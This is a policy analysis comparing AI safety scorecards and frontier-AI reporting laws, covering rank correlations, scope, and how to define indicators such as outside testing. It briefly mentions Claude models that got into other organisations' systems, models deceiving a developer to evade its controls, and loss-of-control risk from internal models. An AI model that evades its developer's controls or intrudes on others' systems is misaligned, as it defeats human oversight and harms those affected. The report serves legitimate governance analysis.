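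Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, published in winter 2025, to a C, but its score was only 0.02 points short of a C+. Larger changes in rank are also hard to interpret. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but the institute had also added two indicators, on serious safety incidents and on military use. xAI got an F in the domain that contains them, and reviewers pointed to incidents involving its Grok model. For the first time, xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Some of xAI's fall may therefore reflect the new indicators and the unanswered survey rather than weaker precautions.

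Stelling and colleagues gave companies scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 51%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades.

The average score on the transparency index was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators since 2024 and scored some companies for the first time, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

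All three groups give most companies low marks, but their scales have no common unit. Anthropic's safety framework earned a B− from the institute's reviewers and 34% from Stelling and colleagues. Each was the highest mark that group gave any framework, although by school standards a B− is respectable and 34% is a failure. The companies' rankings are easier to compare.

### Ranking the five shared developers

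The three groups cover 20 developers between them. This table ranks the five that appear on every scorecard, with 1 as the best. Wan and colleagues scored Google as a whole, while the other two groups scored Google DeepMind.

| Developer | SaferAI | Institute, safety frameworks | Institute, overall | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
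| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A rank correlation expresses how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* companies without ties, the formula is:

```
rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

With five companies, the bottom of the fraction is 5 × 24 = 120. SaferAI and the institute's safety-frameworks domain differ by one place on Google DeepMind and one on Meta, so the squared differences add up to 2:

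```
1 − (6 × 2) / 120 = 0.9
```

SaferAI and the transparency index differ by one place on OpenAI, one on Meta and two on Google DeepMind. The squares are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6:

```
1 − (6 × 6) / 120 = 0.7
```

The institute's overall ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with the transparency index.

These figures are far too unreliable to compare with the lower average correlation of 0.54 between ESG raters, because five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways. If one scorecard's ranking were random, its correlation with another's would be 0.9 or more in 5 of those 120 cases, and 0.7 or more in 14, or about one in nine.

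The agreement also comes entirely from Anthropic and xAI, which sit at the same ends of the table in all three scorecards. Each scorecard ranks the other three companies differently. SaferAI's order is OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind; the institute's is OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta; and the transparency index's is Google, OpenAI, Meta. The correlation between SaferAI and the transparency index for these three companies is −0.5.

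Small changes in the data can change these correlations substantially. Only one percentage point separates Meta from Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scores. If the two swapped places, SaferAI's correlation with the institute would rise from 0.9 to 1, and its correlation with the transparency index from 0.7 to 0.9. Adding a company can lower the correlation. SaferAI and the transparency index both cover Amazon, but SaferAI ranks it fifth of six and the transparency index ranks it third. Including Amazon reduces their correlation from 0.7 to 0.54, which matches the ESG average only by coincidence. The institute and the transparency index share eight companies, and across all eight their correlation is 0.79 rather than 0.9.

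Agreement between scorecards also depends on their dates. Stelling and colleagues assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which is about a year older than much of the evidence in the institute's summer index. The institute's winter edition is closer in date, and its overall ranking still had xAI ahead of Meta. SaferAI's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with the winter edition's overall ranking and 0.9 with the summer edition's. Choosing a different edition of the same index therefore changes the result as much as choosing a different scorecard.

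### Where the disagreements come from

Berg and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement among ESG ratings came from scope, measurement and weights. Five developers are too few for the same statistical analysis of AI safety scorecards, but individual cases show that all three contribute to the disagreement.

The difference in scope is clearest for IBM, which has the highest score in the history of the transparency index but is not rated by either of the other groups. The institute looks mainly for companies with the most capable models, which it identifies partly from a public leaderboard, while SaferAI covers only companies that have published a safety framework. The indicators also differ. IBM earned its 95 points partly through disclosures on topics such as training data and energy use, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. A customer worried about where a model's training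 data came from could reasonably rely on that score, but it would not help someone who wanted to know what IBM would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

IBM's score also reflects the effort it put into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own transparency reports and discussed them with the researchers, as IBM did. The institute's index also involves choices about scope, such as counting whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A developer could oppose such a ban and still test its models thoroughly, so whether the indicator belongs in a safety index depends on the reader's views about policy.

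Groups can measure outside testing differently. Wan and colleagues ask whether a company discloses which outside organisations evaluated its model before release. The institute asks whether independent experts had meaningful access to the model and, in its survey, whether the evaluators had financial ties to the company. Its reviewers noted that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence. A developer that named an evaluator it had paid could therefore get full credit for disclosure from Wan and colleagues but only partial credit from the institute's reviewers. SaferAI would instead look at the commitments to outside scrutiny in the developer's framework.

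### Meta and Google DeepMind

Differences in scope, measurement and weights all affect how the scorecards rank Meta and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI ranks Meta higher, mainly because of the difference in scope already described. Stelling and colleagues add that Meta's framework makes firmer promises than Google DeepMind's, which relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta's framework sets out specific scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and its score of 41% for modelling risks was the highest of the twelve companies.

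Their scores for each dimension show how close the result was:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 20% | 27% |
| Governance | 15% | 11% |
| **Overall** | **21%** | **20%** |

Google DeepMind scores seven points higher than Meta on treating risks and lower on everything else. Meta is slightly ahead if all categories are weighted equally, but a rater who gave the most weight to safeguards and security would put Google DeepMind ahead.

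The institute's summer index suggests that differences in scope do not fully explain the disagreement. Its safety-frameworks domain leaves out most of the research and model cards that AI Lab Watch counted, yet Google DeepMind still received a C to Meta's C−. The reviewers' comments nevertheless resemble SaferAI's findings. They praised Meta for its "strong threat modeling" and Google DeepMind for matching security to the level of danger, but criticised Google DeepMind for having no audit and no clear decision-maker. The two groups seem to have noticed many of the same strengths and weaknesses but combined them differently.

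That would be a disagreement about weights. Differences in weights contributed little to the divergence between ESG ratings, but they can easily change the order of two companies with almost equal scores. But both Meta and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks before the institute's reviewers read them, so changes in the text could also explain the new order.

### A near-experiment on measurement

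The institute came close to isolating measurement from the other causes of disagreement. For its safety-frameworks domain, it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI had compiled, but had its own reviewers do the grading. However, the two groups did not judge the same documents with the same weights, so differences between their rankings may not come from measurement alone. For the same reason, the 0.9 correlation between the rankings does not by itself show that different graders largely agree once they share a set of indicators.

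This test is unreliable for several reasons. The groups read different versions of some frameworks, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued new ones in April 2026. Of the five companies, only OpenAI and xAI still had frameworks from 2025. SaferAI fixed its weights in advance, while the institute let each reviewer choose their own. Some reviewers also marked Anthropic down for retreating from an earlier promise to pause development, a change that a score for a single version of its framework need not reflect.

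The institute's reviewers also considered evidence from outside the frameworks, including companies' survey answers. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no framework, but each received a D− because it had signed a general set of commitments and had a dedicated safety team. SaferAI's method would have had nothing to score for either company.

These differences could have made the two rankings less alike, while the shared evidence could have made them more alike. Reviewers who start from material that SaferAI selected are likely to notice and miss the same things SaferAI did. The 0.9 figure could therefore overstate or understate how well independent graders would agree. A better test would give two groups the same versions of the frameworks and the same weights, and have each group find its own evidence in the text.

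### Why the same company comes first

Anthropic may lead every ranking because it really does more than the other four, and some of the evidence for this is fairly strong. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic discloses nearly everything OpenAI discloses, and more. The two exceptions are a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in its models and a policy on how long it keeps user data. Anthropic did this without submitting a transparency report, although submitting one usually raises a company's score. It also had the institute's highest grade for current harms, a domain that depends less on what companies write about themselves because it draws partly on tests run by other organisations.

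However, better disclosure can raise a company's score on all three scorecards even if the company is no safer. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If Anthropic described its precautions too favourably, several raters could repeat the mistake. The raters also use one another's work. Besides SaferAI's evidence, the institute used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research to grade existential safety. The scorecards' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each group had investigated separately.

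The third possibility is a rater effect, as among ESG raters, where a general impression of a company influences its score in each category. On the institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six domains, although the domains range from whistleblowing to the results of safety tests. SaferAI's scores are less uniform. Anthropic comes first on treating risks and on governance, but on analysing and evaluating risks it ties with Google DeepMind and xAI, behind OpenAI and Meta. SaferAI's researchers scored one narrow criterion at a time, while the institute's reviewers gave one broad grade per domain, which a general impression could more easily influence.

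This pattern would also appear if three companies simply put more work into safety of every kind. The institute's reviewers did not give each company the same grade in every area. Alibaba Cloud got a C− for current harms and an F for risk assessment, and reviewers criticised several companies whose treatment of whistleblowers fell short of their written policies.

Individual reviewers' grades would help to show whether there is a rater effect. One is likely if a reviewer who is unusually generous to a company in one domain is also unusually generous to it in the others. The institute keeps those grades confidential and publishes only averages. It could release the individual grades without names, using a code to show which ones came from the same reviewer.

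## Scope: which practices developers should report

Each group that scores AI developers decides which harms and companies to include, which is why IBM leads the transparency index but is missing from the other two current scorecards. These decisions affect the results. Legislators in the European Union and three American states have had to make similar decisions, which are useful to designers of metrics because developers must produce the reports the law requires, while they can ignore a rater's survey, as xAI did.

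### Current schemes and their status

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can do this. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with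 the Act.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by requesting documents, examining models, imposing fines and having models withdrawn from the market. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the Commission says its AI Office still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

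California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment rewriting it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, the first state law to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, but developers have until 2028 to meet the Illinois law's framework and audit requirements.

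Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "a de facto national compliance standard", but their future is uncertain. The firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but courts or Congress could override one, so a metric should not depend entirely on any single statute.

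The G7 has a voluntary alternative, a questionnaire that developers have been able to answer since February 2025 under its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD publishes their answers. China regulates services more than models. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

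| Scheme | Who it covers | Main topics | Public | Regulators only | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Safety framework, risk assessment, safeguards, security, responsibilities, incidents | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
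| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Ten framework topics, a report on each new model, incidents, internal use | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Same, plus a statement of ownership | Same as California | Same as California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
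| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Same as New York, plus an annual outside audit | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Same as California | Same as New York |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting | Any developer that volunteers | Risk management, security, governance, incidents, labelling of AI content | The developer's answers | Nothing | None |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Training data, content, labelling, personal data | Names of registered services | Security assessments and details of algorithms | Warnings, correction orders, suspension, and fines under other laws |

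California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the EU maximum at 3% of turnover or more, which is more than fifteen times California's percentage.

### Which harms count

The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

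The three state laws cover less. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

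The state definition excludes some harms that many people would expect a safety law to cover. If a criminal gang closely supervises a model while it attacks a power grid, the attack appears to fall outside the cyberattack part of the definition, because the model is acting under human oversight. The EU code would cover this attack, because its cyber risk includes making attacks easier for malicious people. The state definition also leaves out manipulation.

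Requiring a single incident also excludes harm spread across many separate incidents. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users who later killed themselves. Each death would be a separate incident, so even a large number of them would not meet the state threshold of 50 people. Under the EU code, a provider must report even one death within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

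The state laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. A developer whose model helps the American military choose targets would therefore not have to report that use. The institute, however, includes military use as an indicator, and its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Some people regard military use as a central safety question, and others regard it as a matter for elected governments. A metric can serve both groups if it keeps military use separate, so that readers can leave it out.

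### Risk to the company and harm to others

Within the chosen harms, a designer still has to decide which matters are important enough to report. Accountants call this test materiality, a term with two senses. A matter is financially material if it could affect the company's value enough to influence an investor, and material in its impact if the company's conduct could seriously harm other people or the environment. Sustainability standard-setters disagree about which sense should govern company reports.

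The choice matters most for a severe risk that falls mainly on outsiders. Imagine a developer worth $50 billion, with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its model helps someone carry out an attack causing $1 trillion in harm. Multiplying each possible loss by its probability gives the expected loss:

```
outsiders: $1 trillion × 0.001       = $1 billion a year
owners:    $50 billion × 0.001       = $50 million a year, at most
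owners, if investigators trace one
attack in five to the developer:
           $50 billion × 0.001 × 0.2 = $10 million a year
```

The owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most a twentieth of the outsiders' loss. If investigators would probably never trace the attack to the developer, that limit falls to a hundredth. An expected loss of $10 million a year is 0.02% of the company's value, which an investor could reasonably ignore.

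A financial test might still capture some of the risk. Companies often warn investors about unlikely events that could bankrupt them, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus reportedly did so in strong terms. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies might also care about a $1 trillion loss spread across the economy. But a general warning in a prospectus can omit the test results and safeguards that outsiders would need to judge the risk.

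The state laws use the impact sense. Under all three, a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage to property. A scandal that cut a developer's share value by $100 billion would not be a catastrophe under these laws, but an attack that destroyed $2 billion of other people's property could be.

Impact is a better test than financial risk for safety commitments, because they are promises to reduce harm. Investors can use a report on harm to others to estimate what it might cost the company, but the public could learn little about its own exposure from a report on financial risk. Almost anything a large company does could harm someone, so impact needs a threshold. The states' threshold of 50 people and $1 billion is one attempt. A rater might choose lower numbers, or count harm across many small incidents, but should publish the threshold so that others can use it.

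### Policies, processes and outcomes

A developer can report that it will invite outside testers (a policy), that the testers had access to a model for ten days (a process), or what they found and what harm the model later caused (outcomes). The state laws require some reporting of each kind. Large developers must publish a framework, and with each new model they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report serious incidents to the state.

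Policies are the easiest of these to compare, as Christensen and colleagues found among ESG raters, but they show only what a company intends to do. The state laws let the attorney general seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but also gives developers a reason to promise less or use vaguer language.

Outcomes are more informative, but a count of incidents depends heavily on how "incident" is defined. California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU code requires a provider to report such a theft within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt. The same theft could therefore count as an incident in the EU but not in California.

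The four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems show the same problem. In California, they would count only if someone had been killed or injured, the harm had reached the catastrophic threshold, or a model had deceived Anthropic to evade its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, so it could cover the four cases even if none of these conditions were met.

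Reporting deadlines also differ. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. EU deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. To compare how quickly developers report, a rater would need the date each developer learned of the incident, because the report date alone could reflect only which law applied.

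Raters who must choose what to measure should prioritize processes that have already taken place. For example, the number of days testers had with a model shows what the developer did, and raters can count it without waiting for an accident. But a long test can still be poor, so raters should also report the testers' findings wherever possible.

### Company, model or deployment

Some facts apply to a whole company, such as how it treats whistleblowers, while others apply to a single model, such as its score on a test of biological knowledge. Safeguards can differ even between deployments of the same model. A developer may filter dangerous requests in its chat app, apply fewer filters for trusted business customers, and have no control over a copy that users have downloaded.

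A company-wide score hides these differences. For its risk assessment domain, the institute looks only at each developer's best-known model. This makes comparison easier, but a developer could neglect its other models without losing marks.

The EU code addresses this by treating all versions of a model together, including the most advanced versions that have few or no safeguards. Signatories must also update their report on a model if a change undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. Such changes include giving the model new tools or letting it use more computing power to answer questions.

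The state laws require a new public report when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. But each large developer explains in its own framework how it defines "substantially modified." Two developers could make similar changes, and one might publish three reports in a year while the other published none, so the number of reports would be a poor measure of transparency.

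A metric should record each fact at the level where it applies: whistleblower policies by company, test results by model version, and safeguards by deployment. It should also state which version and date each fact describes. A customer could then look up the product it is buying, and a rater could still combine these records into a company score.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer's staff can use a model long before its public release, and some models are never released. The model may write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Withholding it from customers reduces misuse by outsiders but doesn't stop the model from evading the developer's controls. All three state laws require frameworks to address that risk.

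Every three months, large developers must also send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California but needs the state's agreement to do so in New York or Illinois. These summaries are exempt from public records laws. Developers have to publish a report on a model only when they make it available to others, so the public may never learn that an internal model exists.

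The EU code has a similar gap. Signatories must assess risks throughout development, but they need not give the AI Office a full report on a model until they put it on the market. A model that never goes on the market may therefore never have a full report.

A metric that leaves out internal use would reward a developer for withholding a dangerous model from release, regardless of whether the developer had taken precautions for its own staff's use of the model. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use. A public indicator could record whether the developer assessed each model before staff began using it extensively. The developer could report the number of models and assessments without naming secret projects.

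### Which developers to include

All three state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must publish frameworks. Smaller developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

The revenue test exempts small companies from much of the paperwork, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. California acknowledges in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

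The computing threshold is also an imperfect substitute for capability, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The EU instead defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. However, it presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Some developers may therefore face the EU's stricter duties but none of the states'.

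Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above either threshold, because many developers don't publish how much computing power they used. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, which would give raters a common starting point.

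Raters should select developers by what their models can do. They should not adopt SaferAI's requirement that a developer have a published framework, because it leaves out the companies that have promised least. If a capable developer has no legal duty to report an item, the scorecard should mark it "not required" so that readers can decide whether to hold its absence against the company.

### A common core

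The three state laws have the same ten framework topics: outside standards, capability thresholds, safeguards, review before a model goes into use, third-party assessment, updates to the framework, security of model weights, incidents, internal governance and internal use. The EU code covers most of them too, often in more detail. This overlap could form a common core that every rater would report in the same way:

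- **Framework:** the version in force, its date, and what changed and why.
- **Thresholds:** the level of capability or risk at which the developer applies stronger safeguards, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- **Assessment:** for each model, which of these risks the developer assessed and whether the model reached a threshold.
- **Outside evaluation:** whether outsiders tested the model before release, who they were and how much access they had.
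- **Safeguards:** what the developer did in response to the results.
- **Security:** what kind of attacker the protection of the weights is meant to stop.
- **Responsibility:** who can approve or stop a release, and who checks that person's work.
- **Incidents:** how many the developer has reported, by type and under which definition.
- **Internal use:** whether the developer assessed each model before extensive use by its own staff.

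The list goes somewhat beyond what any single scheme makes public. For example, the state laws require only a summary of how far outside evaluators took part, not the number of days they had access. The EU code is stricter about explanations, requiring signatories to explain their choice of independent evaluator or justify not using one.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) showed that a common layout is workable by arranging parts of developers' frameworks side by side under the EU code's measures, such as the one on deciding whether to release a model. It could include Meta, which had refused to sign the code, because Meta had published a framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no frameworks to include, which limits what a common layout can compare.

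The core also depends on definitions that don't yet exist. The state laws specify which topics developers must describe but not which units to use. California and Illinois require only a description of how a developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe in detail how they "handle" each one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which makes the text easier for software to collect but doesn't make developers' thresholds comparable. New York officials can add reporting requirements by regulation, so they could require a common form without a new law.

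China's rules overlap least with this core because they focus on services' outputs and data handling, and the assessments go to the government. The institute's reviewers attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to China's regulatory environment, since none of the three had published a framework. Answers to the G7 questionnaire would fit the core better, but participation is voluntary and developers answer in their own words.

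### A narrow core or a broad scope

Raters could start using a narrow core now, which is its main advantage. Developers already have to produce much of the information, and large developers risk a penalty under the state laws if they make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. If every rater published the same nine items, readers could see which disagreements came from those items and which came from the attributes each rater had added.

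But legislators chose these topics partly because they could agree on them, and nobody has shown that these practices best prevent catastrophes. The core leaves out manipulation, harm to individual users and military use. It also leaves out plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities, so a developer could report all nine items carefully without having such a plan. The institute includes this planning in its index because it considers it a pressing need.

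A broad scope captures more of this but brings in indicators that reasonable people reject. The institute's 37 indicators include whether a company has signed the EU code. Mistral signed the whole code and came last in the index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Signing is worth recording, but it is a weak guide to the rest of a company's conduct.

It is better to publish the core first and put broader topics in separate sections, each with its own results. Readers interested in manipulation or military use would still find those topics covered, and raters could test a new indicator without affecting comparisons on the others. This keeps the differences in scope that Berg and colleagues consider legitimate and makes them visible. If an excluded practice turns out to prevent serious harm, however, it should be added to the core, even if that interrupts comparisons over time.

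### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help others do the same, and a description of the defences around a model's weights could help someone steal them. Some information is also valuable to competitors, such as the techniques a developer intends to use to develop a model further over the next six months, which EU signatories must describe to the AI Office at a high level.

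But confidentiality also prevents comparison. The institute gave Mistral an F for its safety framework and urged it to publish one. As a signatory of the EU code, Mistral might have given the AI Office a framework that the public can't see. The code requires public summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so an outsider can't always tell a missing framework from a confidential one.

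Incident reports are even harder to compare. All three states keep individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Those totals may show whether incidents are becoming more common across the industry, but not which developers had them. Naming developers could discourage them from looking for incidents or reporting borderline cases, which is a serious argument for anonymity. A compromise would be to publish each developer's incident count only for the most clearly defined types, such as stolen weights, and only after the developer has fixed the weakness that allowed the incident.

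Developers can report most of the common core without publishing dangerous details. A developer can publish that an outside group tested a named model for biological risks for ten days and that the model crossed a threshold, while giving the test questions and the model's answers only to regulators. Similarly, a developer could state which type of attacker its defences are meant to stop without revealing how they work. Samwald and colleagues define one such type as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

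The state laws allow developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Raters could use these explanations to mark an item "withheld" instead of giving it a zero. They should also publish how many items each developer withheld, since a company that withholds most core items has not shown that it is safer than one that reports a poor result.

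## Measurement: turning a promise into an indicator

The nine items in the common core are only topics, so two raters could still score the same developer differently on every one. On outside evaluation, for example, one rater might accept any test by someone who doesn't work for the developer, while another might require a week of access and a published report. Differences in measurement caused more of the divergence between ESG ratings than differences in scope or weights. Raters of AI developers can avoid some of this divergence by agreeing on exactly what each indicator means before scoring.

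### Defining the indicator

To score the White House signatories' promise of outside testing before release, a rater has to settle six things.

The first step is to define the promised act. A promise of outside testing, for example, could mean that outsiders run their own tests on the model, watch the developer's staff run theirs, or read the results afterwards. Outsiders are much more likely to find something the developer missed if they run their own tests, so a strict definition would count only those tests.

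The rater then needs a unit. A yes-or-no answer is easy to score but doesn't distinguish an afternoon of testing from two months. Working days of access are more informative, although a team of twelve can do far more work in ten days than one person can.

The indicator divides the number of models that outsiders tested by the number they could have tested. Three tested models is a good record for a developer that released three, but a poor one for a developer that released twelve.

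The time window covers both the period being scored and the order of events. If testing ends after the developer has decided to release the model, the findings can't affect the decision.

The rater must also decide what evidence to accept. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published themselves, and ignored leaks and press reports. They considered this fairer because each company controlled the evidence about itself. But this means a company can keep its points even if a journalist shows that its account is wrong.

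Finally, the rater needs a rule for missing data that keeps "no", "not reported", "withheld" and "not applicable" apart.

Wan and colleagues give each indicator in their transparency index a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough answer. The notes and the example are especially useful in borderline cases, where a short definition seldom settles the matter. An indicator for outside testing might look like this:

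| Element | Definition |
|---|---|
| Act | People outside the developer run their own tests on the model for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks |
| Unit | Working days from the testers' first access to the end of testing |
| Denominator | Every model above the scorecard's capability threshold that the developer released |
| Time window | Releases in one calendar year, with testing finished before the decision to release |
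| Evidence | A public statement by the testers or, failing that, the developer's model card; the scorer notes which |
| Missing data | The scorer enters "not reported", "withheld" or "not applicable", never zero |

### Two developers that both answer "yes"

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, both say truthfully that outside experts test their models before release, but their practices are very different.

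| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in the year | 3 | 4 |
| Tested by outsiders before release | All 3 | 1 tested, 1 not tested, 2 not reported |
| Working days of access | 40, 30 and 20 | 8 |
| Safeguards during testing | All active | Removed |
| Testers' funding | A fee from Alder | Grants from charities |
| Freedom to publish | Only with Alder's approval | Yes, after a check for hazardous details |

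Outsiders tested all of Alder's models. The share of Birch's models that they tested depends on the rule for missing data. If the rater counts the two unreported models as untested, the share is 1 in 4, or 25%. If the rater leaves them out, it is 1 in 2, or 50%. The true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on whether outsiders tested those two models, and a careful rater would publish that range.

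Alder also gave its testers more time, an average of 30 days per model, compared with 8 days for the one Birch model that was tested. But Alder's testers worked with all the safeguards in place. If they asked for help with 100 steps in making a pathogen and the model refused 95 times, they would learn that the safeguards usually stopped them, but little about what the model could do without them. That matters if someone later gets around the safeguards or steals the weights. Birch's testers would learn what the model can do, but not how well its safeguards would protect the public. Because the two sets of results measure different things, a rater should not compare them directly.

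Independence is harder to classify in practice than in this example. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received no revenue directly from AI developers in 2025 and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated its policy. But according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue that year came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. If an indicator covered only whether developers fund the tester, Transluce could answer "no". A better indicator would record the share and source of the tester's revenue, as Transluce does. Its policy follows AEF-1, a standard that requires outside evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy.

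Testers' freedom to publish determines whether anyone else learns what they found. Alder could keep an alarming result private, while Birch could only ask testers to remove dangerous details. Some real testers do publish their own findings. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has released reports on its pre-release assessments, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Alder does better on coverage and time, and Birch on independence and openness. A reader could reasonably prefer either record, but would have no reason to prefer one if both were simply marked "yes".

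### Why capability results are hard to compare

Dangerous-capability tests measure how well a model could help with something like a biological attack or a cyberattack. Developers choose their own tests and run them in their own ways, so the results, unlike days of access, have no common unit.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares the main benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for hacking ability and concludes that their results are not directly comparable because they differ in the kinds of task, the software around the model and the definition of success. ExploitGym, for instance, has 898 tasks in which a model receives an input that triggers a flaw in a program and must turn it into a working attack. A score of 40% on ExploitGym would mean something very different from 40% on a quiz about computer security.

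Even a test's answer format can hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been unable to register further improvement, so the tie was misleading.

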